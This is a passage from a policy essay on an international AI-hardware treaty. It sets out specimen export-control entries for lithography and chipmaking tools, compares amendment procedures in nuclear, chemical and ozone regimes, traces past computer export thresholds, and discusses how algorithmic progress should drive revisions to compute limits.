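> **2.1 Scarce lithography tools.** This entry covers (a) machines that print patterns on wafers using light or X-rays with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres; (b) machines that do so at a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer, with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less and an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less; and (c) light sources, projection optics, wafer stages and alignment sensors especially designed or prepared for these machines. **2.2 Other tools able to make AI chips.** This entry covers (a) any other machine that can print features of 45 nanometres or less on wafers, by any method; (b) the deposition, etching, inspection, testing and packaging equipment named in the attached schedule, including machines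 for stacking high-bandwidth memory; and (c) parts especially designed or prepared for this equipment. **Explanatory note.** For machines that print with light or X-rays, resolution is 0.25 × wavelength ÷ maximum numerical aperture. Overlay is how accurately a machine aligns a pattern to one it printed earlier, with the wafer held on the same chuck, and is the best figure the machine could reach with any upgrade on sale or with a software limit removed. Machines shipped in pieces count as whole machines. A transfer includes resale and any move to another site. Suppliers may install, repair or update a listed machine, or provide parts for it, only at its declared location. The national authority publishes a list of models under each entry.

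The clause on software limits is stricter than its nuclear counterpart. In the UK's version of the frequency changer entry, a drive with limited performance is exempt if unlocking it requires a controlled key or returning it to the manufacturer. A return requirement would be little obstacle to unlocking a scanner, because scanner manufacturers send engineers to their customers' factories.

Entry 2.2 includes the words "by any method" because the formula only works for machines that use light or X-rays. Imprint machines press a pattern into the coating like a stamp, and electron-beam machines draw it directly. Both already appear in the Wassenaar entry, with their own limits.

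### Four machines put to the test

The table uses ASML's published specifications. The overlay of the used machine is approximate.

| Machine | Resolution at K = 0.25 (nm) | Overlay (nm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E (EUV) | 10 | Not needed | 2.1(a) |
| NXT:2000i (immersion) | 36 | 1.4 | 2.1(b) |
| NXT:1980Di (immersion) | 36 | 1.6 | 2.1(b) |
| XT:1900Gi (used immersion) | 36 | About 6 | 2.2(a) |

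The EUV machine is an easy case because its wavelength is less than a tenth of the limit and no adjustment could bring it close.

The two newer immersion models have the same resolution, but because their overlay differs by 0.2 nanometres, the UK's own entry covers the NXT:2000i and not the NXT:1980Di. The Dutch rules made the same distinction until September 2024. ASML had been selling the NXT:1980Di for years by then, so it had not designed the machine to fit under the limit, whereas Nvidia did design the H20 that way. Factories can use either model for repeated patterning, so a treaty has no good reason to treat them differently.

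The used scanner is the hardest to place. It has the same resolution as the new models and can print a 28-nanometre chip in single exposures, but its poor overlay makes it poorly suited to the repeated patterning that modern accelerators need. Approval and tracking by the Technical Body seem sufficient. Treating it like the newest immersion model, as the MATCH Act would, is simpler to administer and leaves no overlay figure to argue about, but it would also make the Council review sales of old machines that mostly produce chips for cars and appliances.

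Upgrades could make it unclear which machines entry 2.1 covers. ASML's NXT:1950i originally had an overlay of about 2.5 nanometres, just outside the entry, and ASML has sold improvements for its older machines. Under the explanatory note, the entry would cover every NXT:1950i as soon as an upgrade that brought the overlay to 2.4 nanometres went on sale, even if the owner hadn't bought it. Some owners would find that unfair, but the alternative is for inspectors to measure overlay on each machine with test wafers, and to measure it again whenever an engineer has visited.

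## Deciding who may amend the list and by what vote

The specimen entries contain eight numerical limits, and advances in chipmaking will make some of them outdated within a few years. The list will then have to change, and a government that stands to lose business will want to stop the change. Existing agreements differ on whether one government can do so. Any nuclear supplier can block a change, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty can bind a government that voted against one.

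### Forty-eight governments and a three-year cycle

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decides by consensus, so any one of its 48 governments can stop the group from adopting a rule, even if the other 47 support it. The NSG's guidelines, like the Zangger Committee's list, bind exporters only through national law.

NSG governments meet once a year in a plenary. Between plenaries, a Consultative Group discusses the lists, and since 2013 it has been able to refer technical questions to a Technical Experts Group. Examples in the NSG's history (IAEA circular, 2026) include whether a limit has become obsolete and whether a new technology needs an entry. The experts send recommendations to the Consultative Group, and the plenary decides. The experts answer only the questions they receive, and the NSG has no secretariat that might notice a problem on its own.

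The experts' group grew out of a full review of both lists from 2010 to 2013, which produced 54 amendments. The reviewers raised the diameter limit for gas centrifuge rotors from 400 to 650 millimetres, but left it at 400 in the dual-use entries for mandrels, the cores on which a machine shapes a rotor tube. As a result, for about nine years the NSG controlled rotors between 400 and 650 millimetres across but not the mandrels for making them.

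The members corrected this in June 2022. The American version, in the Federal Register's *Commerce Control List* (2023), took effect on 18 August 2023. The rule also contained older changes, so it gives several measurements of the delay.

| Change to the dual-use list | NSG decision | Delay until the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove certain columns for making heavy water | June 2017 | 6 years 2 months |
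| Narrow an entry on tritium equipment to systems for hydrogen isotopes | June 2019 | 4 years 2 months |
| Extend the mandrel entries to 650 mm | June 2022 | 1 year 2 months |

The longest delays did little harm. The columns were already on the trigger list, and the tritium change only corrected wording that exporters could have read too broadly. The mandrel delay mattered more because it left useful goods off the list. Public consultation can't explain the delays, since US law exempts such rules from it. Officials seem to have held several years of changes to publish in one rule.

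The NSG's publication schedule can add to the delay. It posts changes on its website after each plenary, but sends the IAEA a consolidated text only every three years. The IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 together on 21 April 2026. The NSG told NPT parties that May that each government chooses whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA's text. The United States took 13 months to apply the 2022 changes after the IAEA published them. A government that waits for the IAEA's text and then takes equally long will not apply the 2023 decisions until May 2027. Until then, its exporters can ship goods that competitors elsewhere need a licence for, a problem common lists were supposed to solve.

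Nuclear engineering changes slowly enough that the NSG's schedule for amending its lists is tolerable. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) reports on the NSG's behalf that a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices found no need to change the group's special arrangements for enrichment exports. Nvidia, by contrast, released the A800 chip a month after the export rule it was designed to comply with. On the NSG's schedule, the A800 could have been obsolete before an official text covered it.

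### Working around Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement also works by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, members have failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes progress as effectively stalled by Russian vetoes.

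The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Russia had to agree to all of these changes. Consensus evidently still works for changes that do little harm to any member's interests, but it has failed for quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools, where a common control would matter far more.

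Expelling Russia would be difficult because it wouldn't vote for its own removal. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia values its membership partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its interests.

Other governments therefore adopted the blocked controls as national law. France acted in February 2024 and Britain in March, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The United States followed in September, with a licence exception for countries that had comparable controls, according to Fortnam (2024), *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*. The exception gave other countries a reason to copy the American entries without a vote. In 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's list without international consensus for the first time since the invasion, according to Holland High Tech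 (2025), and Britain brought its list broadly into line that December.

The workaround took nearly two years in all, only somewhat faster than going through Wassenaar, where CSIS estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three. However, each country's controls applied as soon as its own government acted. SIPRI also points out that governments had discussed these controls within Wassenaar, so the forum had some use even though it was blocked.

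### Silence as consent in the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, and its negotiators expected the lists of chemicals to need updating. Article XV therefore sets out two procedures. Under the first, for ordinary amendments, a majority of all parties must vote in favour at a special conference, with none voting against. Every party that voted for the amendment must then ratify it.

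Changes to the schedules of chemicals follow a quicker procedure. Any party may send a proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection. If it recommends adoption, the change is approved unless a party objects within another 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. The change takes effect for every party, including any that opposed it, 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. Without an objection, the procedure takes about a year (90 + 90 + 180 days).

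Even so, the schedules stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020, as Kelle explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Published accounts had alleged that Soviet scientists had investigated a more toxic family of nerve agents, the novichoks, but no government brought the matter to the OPCW until somebody used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England.

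| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury |
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding novichoks to Schedule 1 |
| January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends adoption |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts this proposal and a Russian one |
| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect |

The formal procedure took about 20 months, and the whole response took 27. Russia at first objected to the joint proposal but relented after making its own proposal, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. If nobody had objected, the novichok entries could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the objection delayed them by roughly eight months.

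Russia's agreement is a little surprising, since Britain had accused it at the OPCW of involvement in the attack. The annex's wording probably helped. As Kelle notes, it never calls the new chemicals novichoks, so Russia could agree to list them without admitting anything.

Russia also had reason to bargain, because it might lose a vote. In June 2018 the parties had overruled it, 82 to 24, and given the OPCW the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia did get something in return. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

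### Binding a minority in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 2, the parties can make "adjustments", such as an earlier deadline for a chemical already on the protocol's lists. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. A government that can't accept the result has to withdraw from the protocol.

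In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, and the new deadlines took effect in May 2008. They agreed by consensus, as they have on other adjustments, but the threat of a vote may have helped here too.

The original text required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the biggest users extra weight. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this requirement with the separate majorities. A similar rule weighted by computing capacity would give the United States close to a veto. Requiring separate majorities of chip-producing and other countries would protect both groups without giving any one government control.

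A majority can't add new chemicals in this way, because adding them takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

The chemical treaty's quick procedure is a better model than the ozone procedure for listing AI hardware, because it covers additions as well as changes to existing entries. The ozone procedure would suit tightening an agreed limit, such as the cap on annual chip production in the MIRI draft.

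### What the MIRI draft lets its officials change

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to technical definitions, and any member of the Executive Council (at first the United States and China) can veto them. Other parties may recommend formal amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote on changes that will bind them.

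If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

These emergency powers do not extend to the definitions of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, so the Technical Body can't change those definitions provisionally while the Council considers the matter. It can still update them without a formal amendment, because Article XIV lets it change "specific definitions" relevant to several articles, including the one on chip production and trade, subject to the veto. Only fundamental changes to the purpose of these articles or to the governance structure clearly need an amendment.

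For EUV machines the gap hardly matters, because few could change hands before the Council acted. It matters more for chips and memory, because a new accelerator that fell outside the definition might spread as quickly as Samsung's memory did in the weeks before the American controls. Companies in party states could trade it without telling anyone until the definition changed.

The draft also leaves unclear what happens if the Council does nothing. Article III says the Technical Body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council has to approve them. Article XIV says it "may change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a member objects. Neither article sets a deadline for objecting. Under the Article XIV reading, an ordinary change would stand if the Council did nothing, but an emergency change would not. A Director-General with an urgent change should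 therefore submit it as both an ordinary and an emergency change.

It is also unclear whether a Council member could use its general veto to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days were up. If so, the United States or China could cancel such a change at once.

Formal amendments are easy, at least for the two Council members. Scher and colleagues write that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but under Article XIV of their draft, the Council circulates a proposed amendment with its reasons, and the amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree. Two governments could therefore add a duty for every other party without any other parliament approving it. Scher and colleagues mention the chemical treaty's separate procedures and suggest that their draft could include similar language.

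| Procedure | Who can propose | Who can stop a change | Is an objector bound? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | Members | Any member | No, because it can block the change | Yearly decisions, then 1 to 6 years in the US examples |
| Wassenaar | Members | Any member | No, for the same reason | Up to 3 years, then national law |
| Chemical treaty, schedules | Any party | More than a third of the parties voting | Yes | About 1 year, or 20 months for novichoks |
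| Ozone treaty, adjustments | Any party | More than a third of the parties voting, or half of either group | Yes | About 1 year |
| MIRI draft, definitions | Technical Body | The United States or China | Yes, except for those two | No deadline |

### When a technical change enlarges a duty

The argument for slower procedures is that changing a definition can create obligations that no parliament approved. Suppose a university owns 12 H100s. Under the MIRI draft it can keep them without monitoring, because the threshold is 16. If the Director-General changes that one number to eight, the university has to declare them and admit inspectors, or move them into somebody else's data centre.

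The 2019 changes to Schedule 1 also enlarged duties by bringing the new nerve agents under especially strict declaration and inspection rules, according to Costanzi Research. The OPCW had to publish a guide to the consequences, *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). But the convention already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on a schedule. The MIRI draft's trade rules depend much more on definitions, since trade between parties needs approval only if the processor counts as an AI chip.

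In 1977, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland made a similar objection to listing heavy water plants, and an American court has since taken a related one seriously. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court declined to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It reasoned that making such decisions binding in domestic law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have delegated lawmaking to an international body. The US Clean Air Act expressly recognises formal adjustments to the protocol, but this decision was not one, so the ruling seems to leave room for a procedure that Congress has approved in advance.

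Defenders of quick procedures can reply that governments consent to them when they join. A parliament considering the chemical treaty can see from Article XV that the schedules may grow. This reply is good if the treaty also limits what the quick procedure can do, but much weaker if a parliament has to accept in advance whatever definition of "AI chip" two foreign governments may later agree on.

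Allowing only "technical" changes is a weak limit, because lowering a threshold is technical in form even when it affects thousands of people. The chemical treaty's negotiators mostly avoided this problem by assigning whole parts of the text to one procedure or the other. All changes to the schedules use the quick procedure, whatever their effect. The rules on challenge inspections, which a party can demand at a suspected site, can change only by formal amendment. The governments that wanted to list novichoks therefore didn't have to prove that the change was technical.

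### A specimen procedure with two tracks

The following article uses the same method. It gives the annexes a quick procedure and reserves changes with wider effects for ratification.

> **Changes to the annexes.** (1) The procedure in this article applies to adding, removing or redefining goods within the classes named in Article II. A new class, a new duty, a duty on finished consumer goods or a cluster threshold below eight H100-equivalents requires an amendment. An amendment takes effect once every member of the Executive Council and two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and binds only the parties that have ratified it. (2) Any party or the Director-General may propose a change. Within 30 days, the Coalition Technical Body publishes an assessment, including an estimate of who would come under a duty for the first time. (3) An addition takes effect 60 days after the proposal unless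 a member of the Executive Council objects and publishes its reasons. A removal needs the consent of every member. A wider definition counts as an addition and a narrower one as a removal. (4) The Director-General may apply a proposed addition of chips or memory immediately, for up to 60 days. No member may cancel this provisional listing, and the Director-General may not repeat it for the same goods. (5) If a member blocks an addition, other parties may still apply it to their own exports, including exports to that member. (6) Each party empowers a national authority to adopt changes without new legislation. The authority publishes each change by the date it takes effect.

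The provisional listing lasts as long as the ordinary procedure, so that control doesn't lapse before the procedure ends. Under the draft's thirty-day limit, a new chip could be controlled in March, uncontrolled in April and controlled again in May. Suppose a company announces a chip just outside the definition on 1 March. The Director-General lists it provisionally that day, the Technical Body publishes its assessment by the end of the month, and the listing becomes permanent on 30 April unless a Council member objects. By comparison, the United States took about a year to close the loophole that allowed sales of the A800. If the assessment shows that the new chip is harmless, the Director-General can withdraw the proposal, and the seller has lost at most two months of sales.

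Paragraph 2 lets every party make proposals because the Director-General may be reluctant to. In the MIRI draft, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once. A Director-General hoping for a second term might hesitate to propose listing a product that matters to the United States or China. A single, longer term would also help.

Paragraph 6 is meant to prevent delays like those in the NSG. Under it, a national authority adopts each change, so the international body's decision does not become domestic law by itself. This should reduce the constitutional problem in the United States, though Congress would still have to empower the authority beforehand.

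The veto is the procedure's most serious weakness. The United States could use it to protect Nvidia, and China to protect Huawei. Having to publish reasons might embarrass a government into giving way over a minor product, but probably not over an important one.

Paragraph 5 copies the workaround that governments used in Wassenaar, where it helped that Russia was not a major supplier of the goods in question. The workaround would be useful against a Chinese veto, because the United States and its allies could still withhold chips and tools. China might refuse to sign the agreement for that reason. The workaround would be much weaker against an American veto, since American companies design most of the chips. The Netherlands and South Korea could threaten to withhold lithography tools or memory, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute over one accelerator.

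A two-thirds vote of all parties, as in the chemical treaty, would give an objector more reason to compromise. But the United States and China are both unlikely to join an agreement that would let smaller countries overrule them on their most important industry. They might accept a vote that only allows more time for negotiation. For instance, two-thirds of the parties could extend a provisional listing once, for another 60 days, so that the objector has to negotiate while the goods are still on hold.

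The parties will also disagree about which procedure applies. A processor that computes with light could count as a new kind of AI chip, which the annex procedure covers, or as a new class of goods, which needs ratification. The Council shouldn't settle such questions, because its members could use the quick annex procedure to impose duties that other parties meant their parliaments to approve. A small panel of lawyers and engineers, chosen by all the parties, would be a better judge.

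The protection for consumer goods could slow the response if gaming cards become good substitutes for accelerators. Extending the list to finished cards would require ratification, and the Kigali amendment took more than two years to come into force. Buyers could collect many cards in that time. Drafters may still prefer this risk to letting officials add consumer goods within 60 days.

The specimen makes additions easier than removals, so the list will tend to grow. Either Council member could refuse to release an obsolete chip until it got something else it wanted. If entries expired every few years, old ones would drop off automatically, but a member could also end a useful control by refusing to renew it. It is safer to require the Technical Body to review every entry every two years and publish the ones it would remove, although a member could still ignore its advice.

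## Resetting the numbers as hardware and algorithms improve

Even with a procedure for changing the annexes, governments would still have to decide what the new numbers should be. They have some practice at this, because they limited exports of fast computers long before they worried about AI chips, and they have raised those limits many times as computers improved. An AI agreement would face the same pressure to raise its limits, but also a pressure to lower them that the older controls did not face.

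### Thirty years of limits on computers

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began measuring computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide which exports needed a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits from 1991 on. The table adds later limits from BIS's rules, which use a different unit, the weighted teraflop (WT).

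| Year | Limit | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Supercomputers generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS, or 2,000 for military buyers | China, Russia, India and similar destinations |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS, or 6,500 for military buyers | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | The same |
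| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | The same |
| 2006 | 0.75 WT | The same |
| 2023 | 70 WT, up from 29 | The same |

The limit grew almost a thousandfold in ten years, though the comparison is rough because the early limits covered more countries than the later ones. It had to rise a good deal because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 limit.

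Officials set the limits by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit at 28,000. The limit of 190,000 reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

GAO objected to this reasoning for years. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* found that the study behind the 1996 increase had no empirical evidence for its conclusion that such computers were uncontrollable. In 2000 GAO called the system ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled machines into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The law required the President to tell Congress about every military use of computers up to that limit. The President's report covered 22 uses, although a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had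 identified 172.

Both complaints seem fair, but they call for different remedies. If clusters made the limit useless, officials could have raised it further or dropped it. If nobody had checked what a buyer could do with 28,000 MTOPS, they should perhaps have left the limit where it was. Officials can judge from availability whether a control can work, but they also need to know the military uses to judge whether it is worth having. If they consider only availability, they will keep raising the limit, and none of the changes in the table lowered it.

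International agreement added delay. Wassenaar's members agreed on a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) shows that the United States amended its control list a year later. The most recent increase in the table took fifteen months. According to the Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), members agreed in December 2021 to raise the threshold from 29 to 70 WT because ordinary servers for banks and hospitals were approaching the old limit. The change took effect in March 2023, after the 60 days' notice to Congress that a 1997 law still required.

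### When the unit itself went out of date

By 2006 officials had also abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, a feature added to cheap desktop processors for multimedia, and so overstated their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. The formula also did not distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers and which officials considered more important for national security.

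The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector machine that performs one trillion operations per second therefore scores 0.9 WT, above the limit of 0.75, while any other machine of the same speed scores 0.3 WT and needs no licence.

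GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that, under the new unit, 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. GAO could not work out from the agencies' documents why they had chosen a threshold of 0.75. The Defense Department replied that such systems last three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer finds useful may still have military uses elsewhere. The same is true of an old accelerator, which can still train models as well as it did before its owner bought a better one.

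The 2006 formula, adjusted peak performance, would be a poor guide to AI chips. It leaves out arithmetic on short numbers, and AI companies now train their models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. By Nvidia's published specifications, the B300 has at least two and a half times the H100's TPP but does only a small fraction of its 64-bit arithmetic, so the formula would rank the B300 as the weaker chip.

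Officials also failed to update some numbers. They left a figure of 500 MTOPS in one paragraph of the US rules for years while raising the main limit several times. An annex's drafters can avoid this by stating each limit once and referring to it by name everywhere else.

### Why some limits have to fall

Better hardware will put the same upward pressure on AI limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the price of a gaming card with a TPP of 1,600 would buy a card that exceeds the 4,800 limit a little over four years later.

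Better algorithms and training data have the opposite effect, because developers can then train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a threefold gain each year, from earlier work by Ho and colleagues. To keep the same hold on what an unmonitored owner could train, the threshold for monitoring would have to shrink at that rate:

threshold after t years = 16 ÷ 3^t

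Sixteen H100-equivalents become 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three.

Improving hardware makes this worse for inspectors, because the smaller cluster also gets cheaper. Together, algorithmic and hardware gains cut the cost of a given training capability 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3). At that rate, the equivalent of a $500,000 cluster of 16 H100s would cost about $8,400 three years later.

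The falling threshold would soon reach ordinary computers, which are themselves getting faster. By MIRI's comparison of the H100 with consumer computers, the threshold starts 48 to 160 times above most of them. If that gap shrinks by a factor of 3.9 each year, the threshold reaches the better home computers in just under three years and the weaker ones in under four. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

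The threshold of 16 H100s leaves a wide margin, so this does not mean that a home computer could train a dangerous system in 2029. Suppose a dangerous project would need 5,000 H100s today. With threefold annual gains, 16 would be enough in a little over five years. A fixed threshold could therefore hold for some years, but nobody knows how many H100s such a project would actually need today.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

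The threefold figure is one of several estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about three, but it uses the prices of running open models, so it supports the figure for training only indirectly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed.

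In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300. The highest estimate in the table below comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which compares the least computation any model had needed at different dates to reach a given score.

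| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the threshold is one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 10 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 years |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 4× (Amodei) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 years |
| 10× (Ho) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 1.2 years |
| 60× (MIRI) | 0.27 | 0.004 | Under 0.0001 | 8 months |

Part of the disagreement is about method. Researchers often don't know how much computation went into a model, and a few odd data points can distort a trend line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of its own approach would show a one-year gain of 5^12, or about 244 million.

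The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure of 60 is for catching up with a capability that another developer has already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier language model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. A secret project could use distillation to match existing systems, but distillation would help much less in building a model more capable than any available to copy. The catch-up figure is therefore probably too high for an agreement aimed at superintelligence.

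A treaty might also slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from using a few innovations at ever larger scale. In its experiments, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this is right, a cap on training computation would slow some of the progress that makes the cap obsolete. Ho calculates that the paper's results imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.23 a year at 10^23 operations, which would bring the threshold down to 1.4 H100s after three years.

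The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates the result by five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Drafters should plan for at least threefold gains, and possibly much larger ones.

### Five ways to reset a limit

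The simplest method is a fixed number with a scheduled review. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 recommended reconsidering any computer limit every two years, according to GAO. That is too slow for AI, because threefold annual gains would leave a threshold nine times too loose after two years. Wassenaar's members dealt with this problem in 2021 by choosing a figure with room for "a few years' growth". A limit that falls over time would instead have to be set lower than currently needed, so it would cover some owners too early.

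Automatic indexing removes the wait for each revision. Sandia National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, suggested that the Commerce Secretary determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production, and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. Other experts proposed tying the limit to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers, so that only a machine fast enough to make the list would need a licence. Both indexes follow hardware, so they would raise an AI threshold that ought to fall as algorithms improve. An index for algorithms would require someone to keep measuring the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

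A limit can also be relative to the best chip on sale, say a tenth of its TPP. This suits a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival, but not a treaty about dangerous capabilities, since the H100 would drop off the list once a chip ten times as fast appeared. By one reading, this has already happened, because a tenth of even the lower TPP estimate for Cerebras's WSE-3 is 25,000, well above the H100's 15,840.

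Under an expiry rule, a limit lapses unless the parties renew it. For a treaty, it would be safer to let only increases lapse. If the parties raised the threshold from 16 to 24 and could not agree to renew the increase two years later, the threshold would go back to 16.

The last method is to change the metric, as officials did in 2006. They had considered several alternatives to MTOPS. Counting processors would have needed no updates, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. A standard speed test gave different results with different operating systems. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the think tank CSIS concluded no measure was adequate and wanted to abolish the controls. Defenders of MTOPS thought an imperfect measure was better than none. The defenders have the better case for AI, because the MIRI draft adds up chips across a cluster, so it covers the linked machines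 that made the old limits ineffective.

Each method gives somebody an opportunity to cheat.

| Method | Who could game it | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number with scheduled review | A government that delays the review; manufacturers that exaggerate what will soon be on general sale | Missed dates; forecasts far above later sales |
| Index of sales | A manufacturer that sells to its own affiliates to make a chip look like a mass-market product | Few independent buyers |
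| Index based on a public ranking | Owners who keep machines off the list or overstate their speed | Large power use with no listed machine; scores that others can't repeat |
| Index of algorithmic progress | A laboratory that hides its best methods | Monitored training runs that do better than the index predicts |
| Limit relative to the best chip | A manufacturer that launches a very fast chip in tiny numbers | Impressive specifications but few deliveries |
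| Expiry unless renewed | A government that withholds consent to gain something else | Objections without technical reasons |
| New metric | A government whose companies' chips score low on it | The same chips scored both ways |

In 2006 GAO criticised officials for relying on the public Top500 ranking, because its entries were self-reported. The Commerce Department replied that the organisers checked entries at random, and that the Defense Department's own tests of comparable machines gave consistent results. An AI treaty would have more trouble with omissions, because a government with a secret cluster would not report it.

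### A specimen review clause

The clause below combines a yearly measurement with some of these methods. It treats the two pressures separately, so that a popular gaming card doesn't become a reason to lift controls on data centre chips.

> **Review of numerical limits.** (1) Each limit appears once, in a single schedule, and other provisions refer to it by name. (2) Every year the Coalition Technical Body measures the least computation it needs to train a model to a fixed score on secret tests, and publishes the result with a margin of error. (3) If the figure has fallen, the Director-General proposes lowering the training limits and the cluster threshold in proportion. (4) If consumer goods exceed a limit for single chips, the Technical Body proposes exempting those goods and leaves the limit unchanged. (5) An increase in any limit lapses after two years unless the parties renew it. (6)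 Before a new metric replaces an old one, the Technical Body scores all listed chips and the best-selling unlisted ones on both metrics and publishes the differences.

The measurement is affordable, since a training run of 10^23 operations would take 16 H100s about 73 days. The MIRI draft already lets the Technical Body test new models so that it can update the training limits. The tests have to stay secret because developers can train a model to do well on questions they know.

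Suppose the Technical Body needs 10^23 operations one year and 4 × 10^22 the next. The cluster threshold should then fall by the same factor of 2.5, from 16 to 6.4. But the specimen procedure for changing the annexes requires ratification for any threshold below eight. With threefold gains each year, the threshold would need to pass eight in less than eight months, and with tenfold gains, in less than four. The floor protects small laboratories from sudden new duties, but it also prevents resets from keeping up with such gains for long.

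A sudden advance would be harder still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would let 2.2 H100-equivalents do the work of 16, and it could come between two yearly measurements.

### Banning the research so that the limits hold

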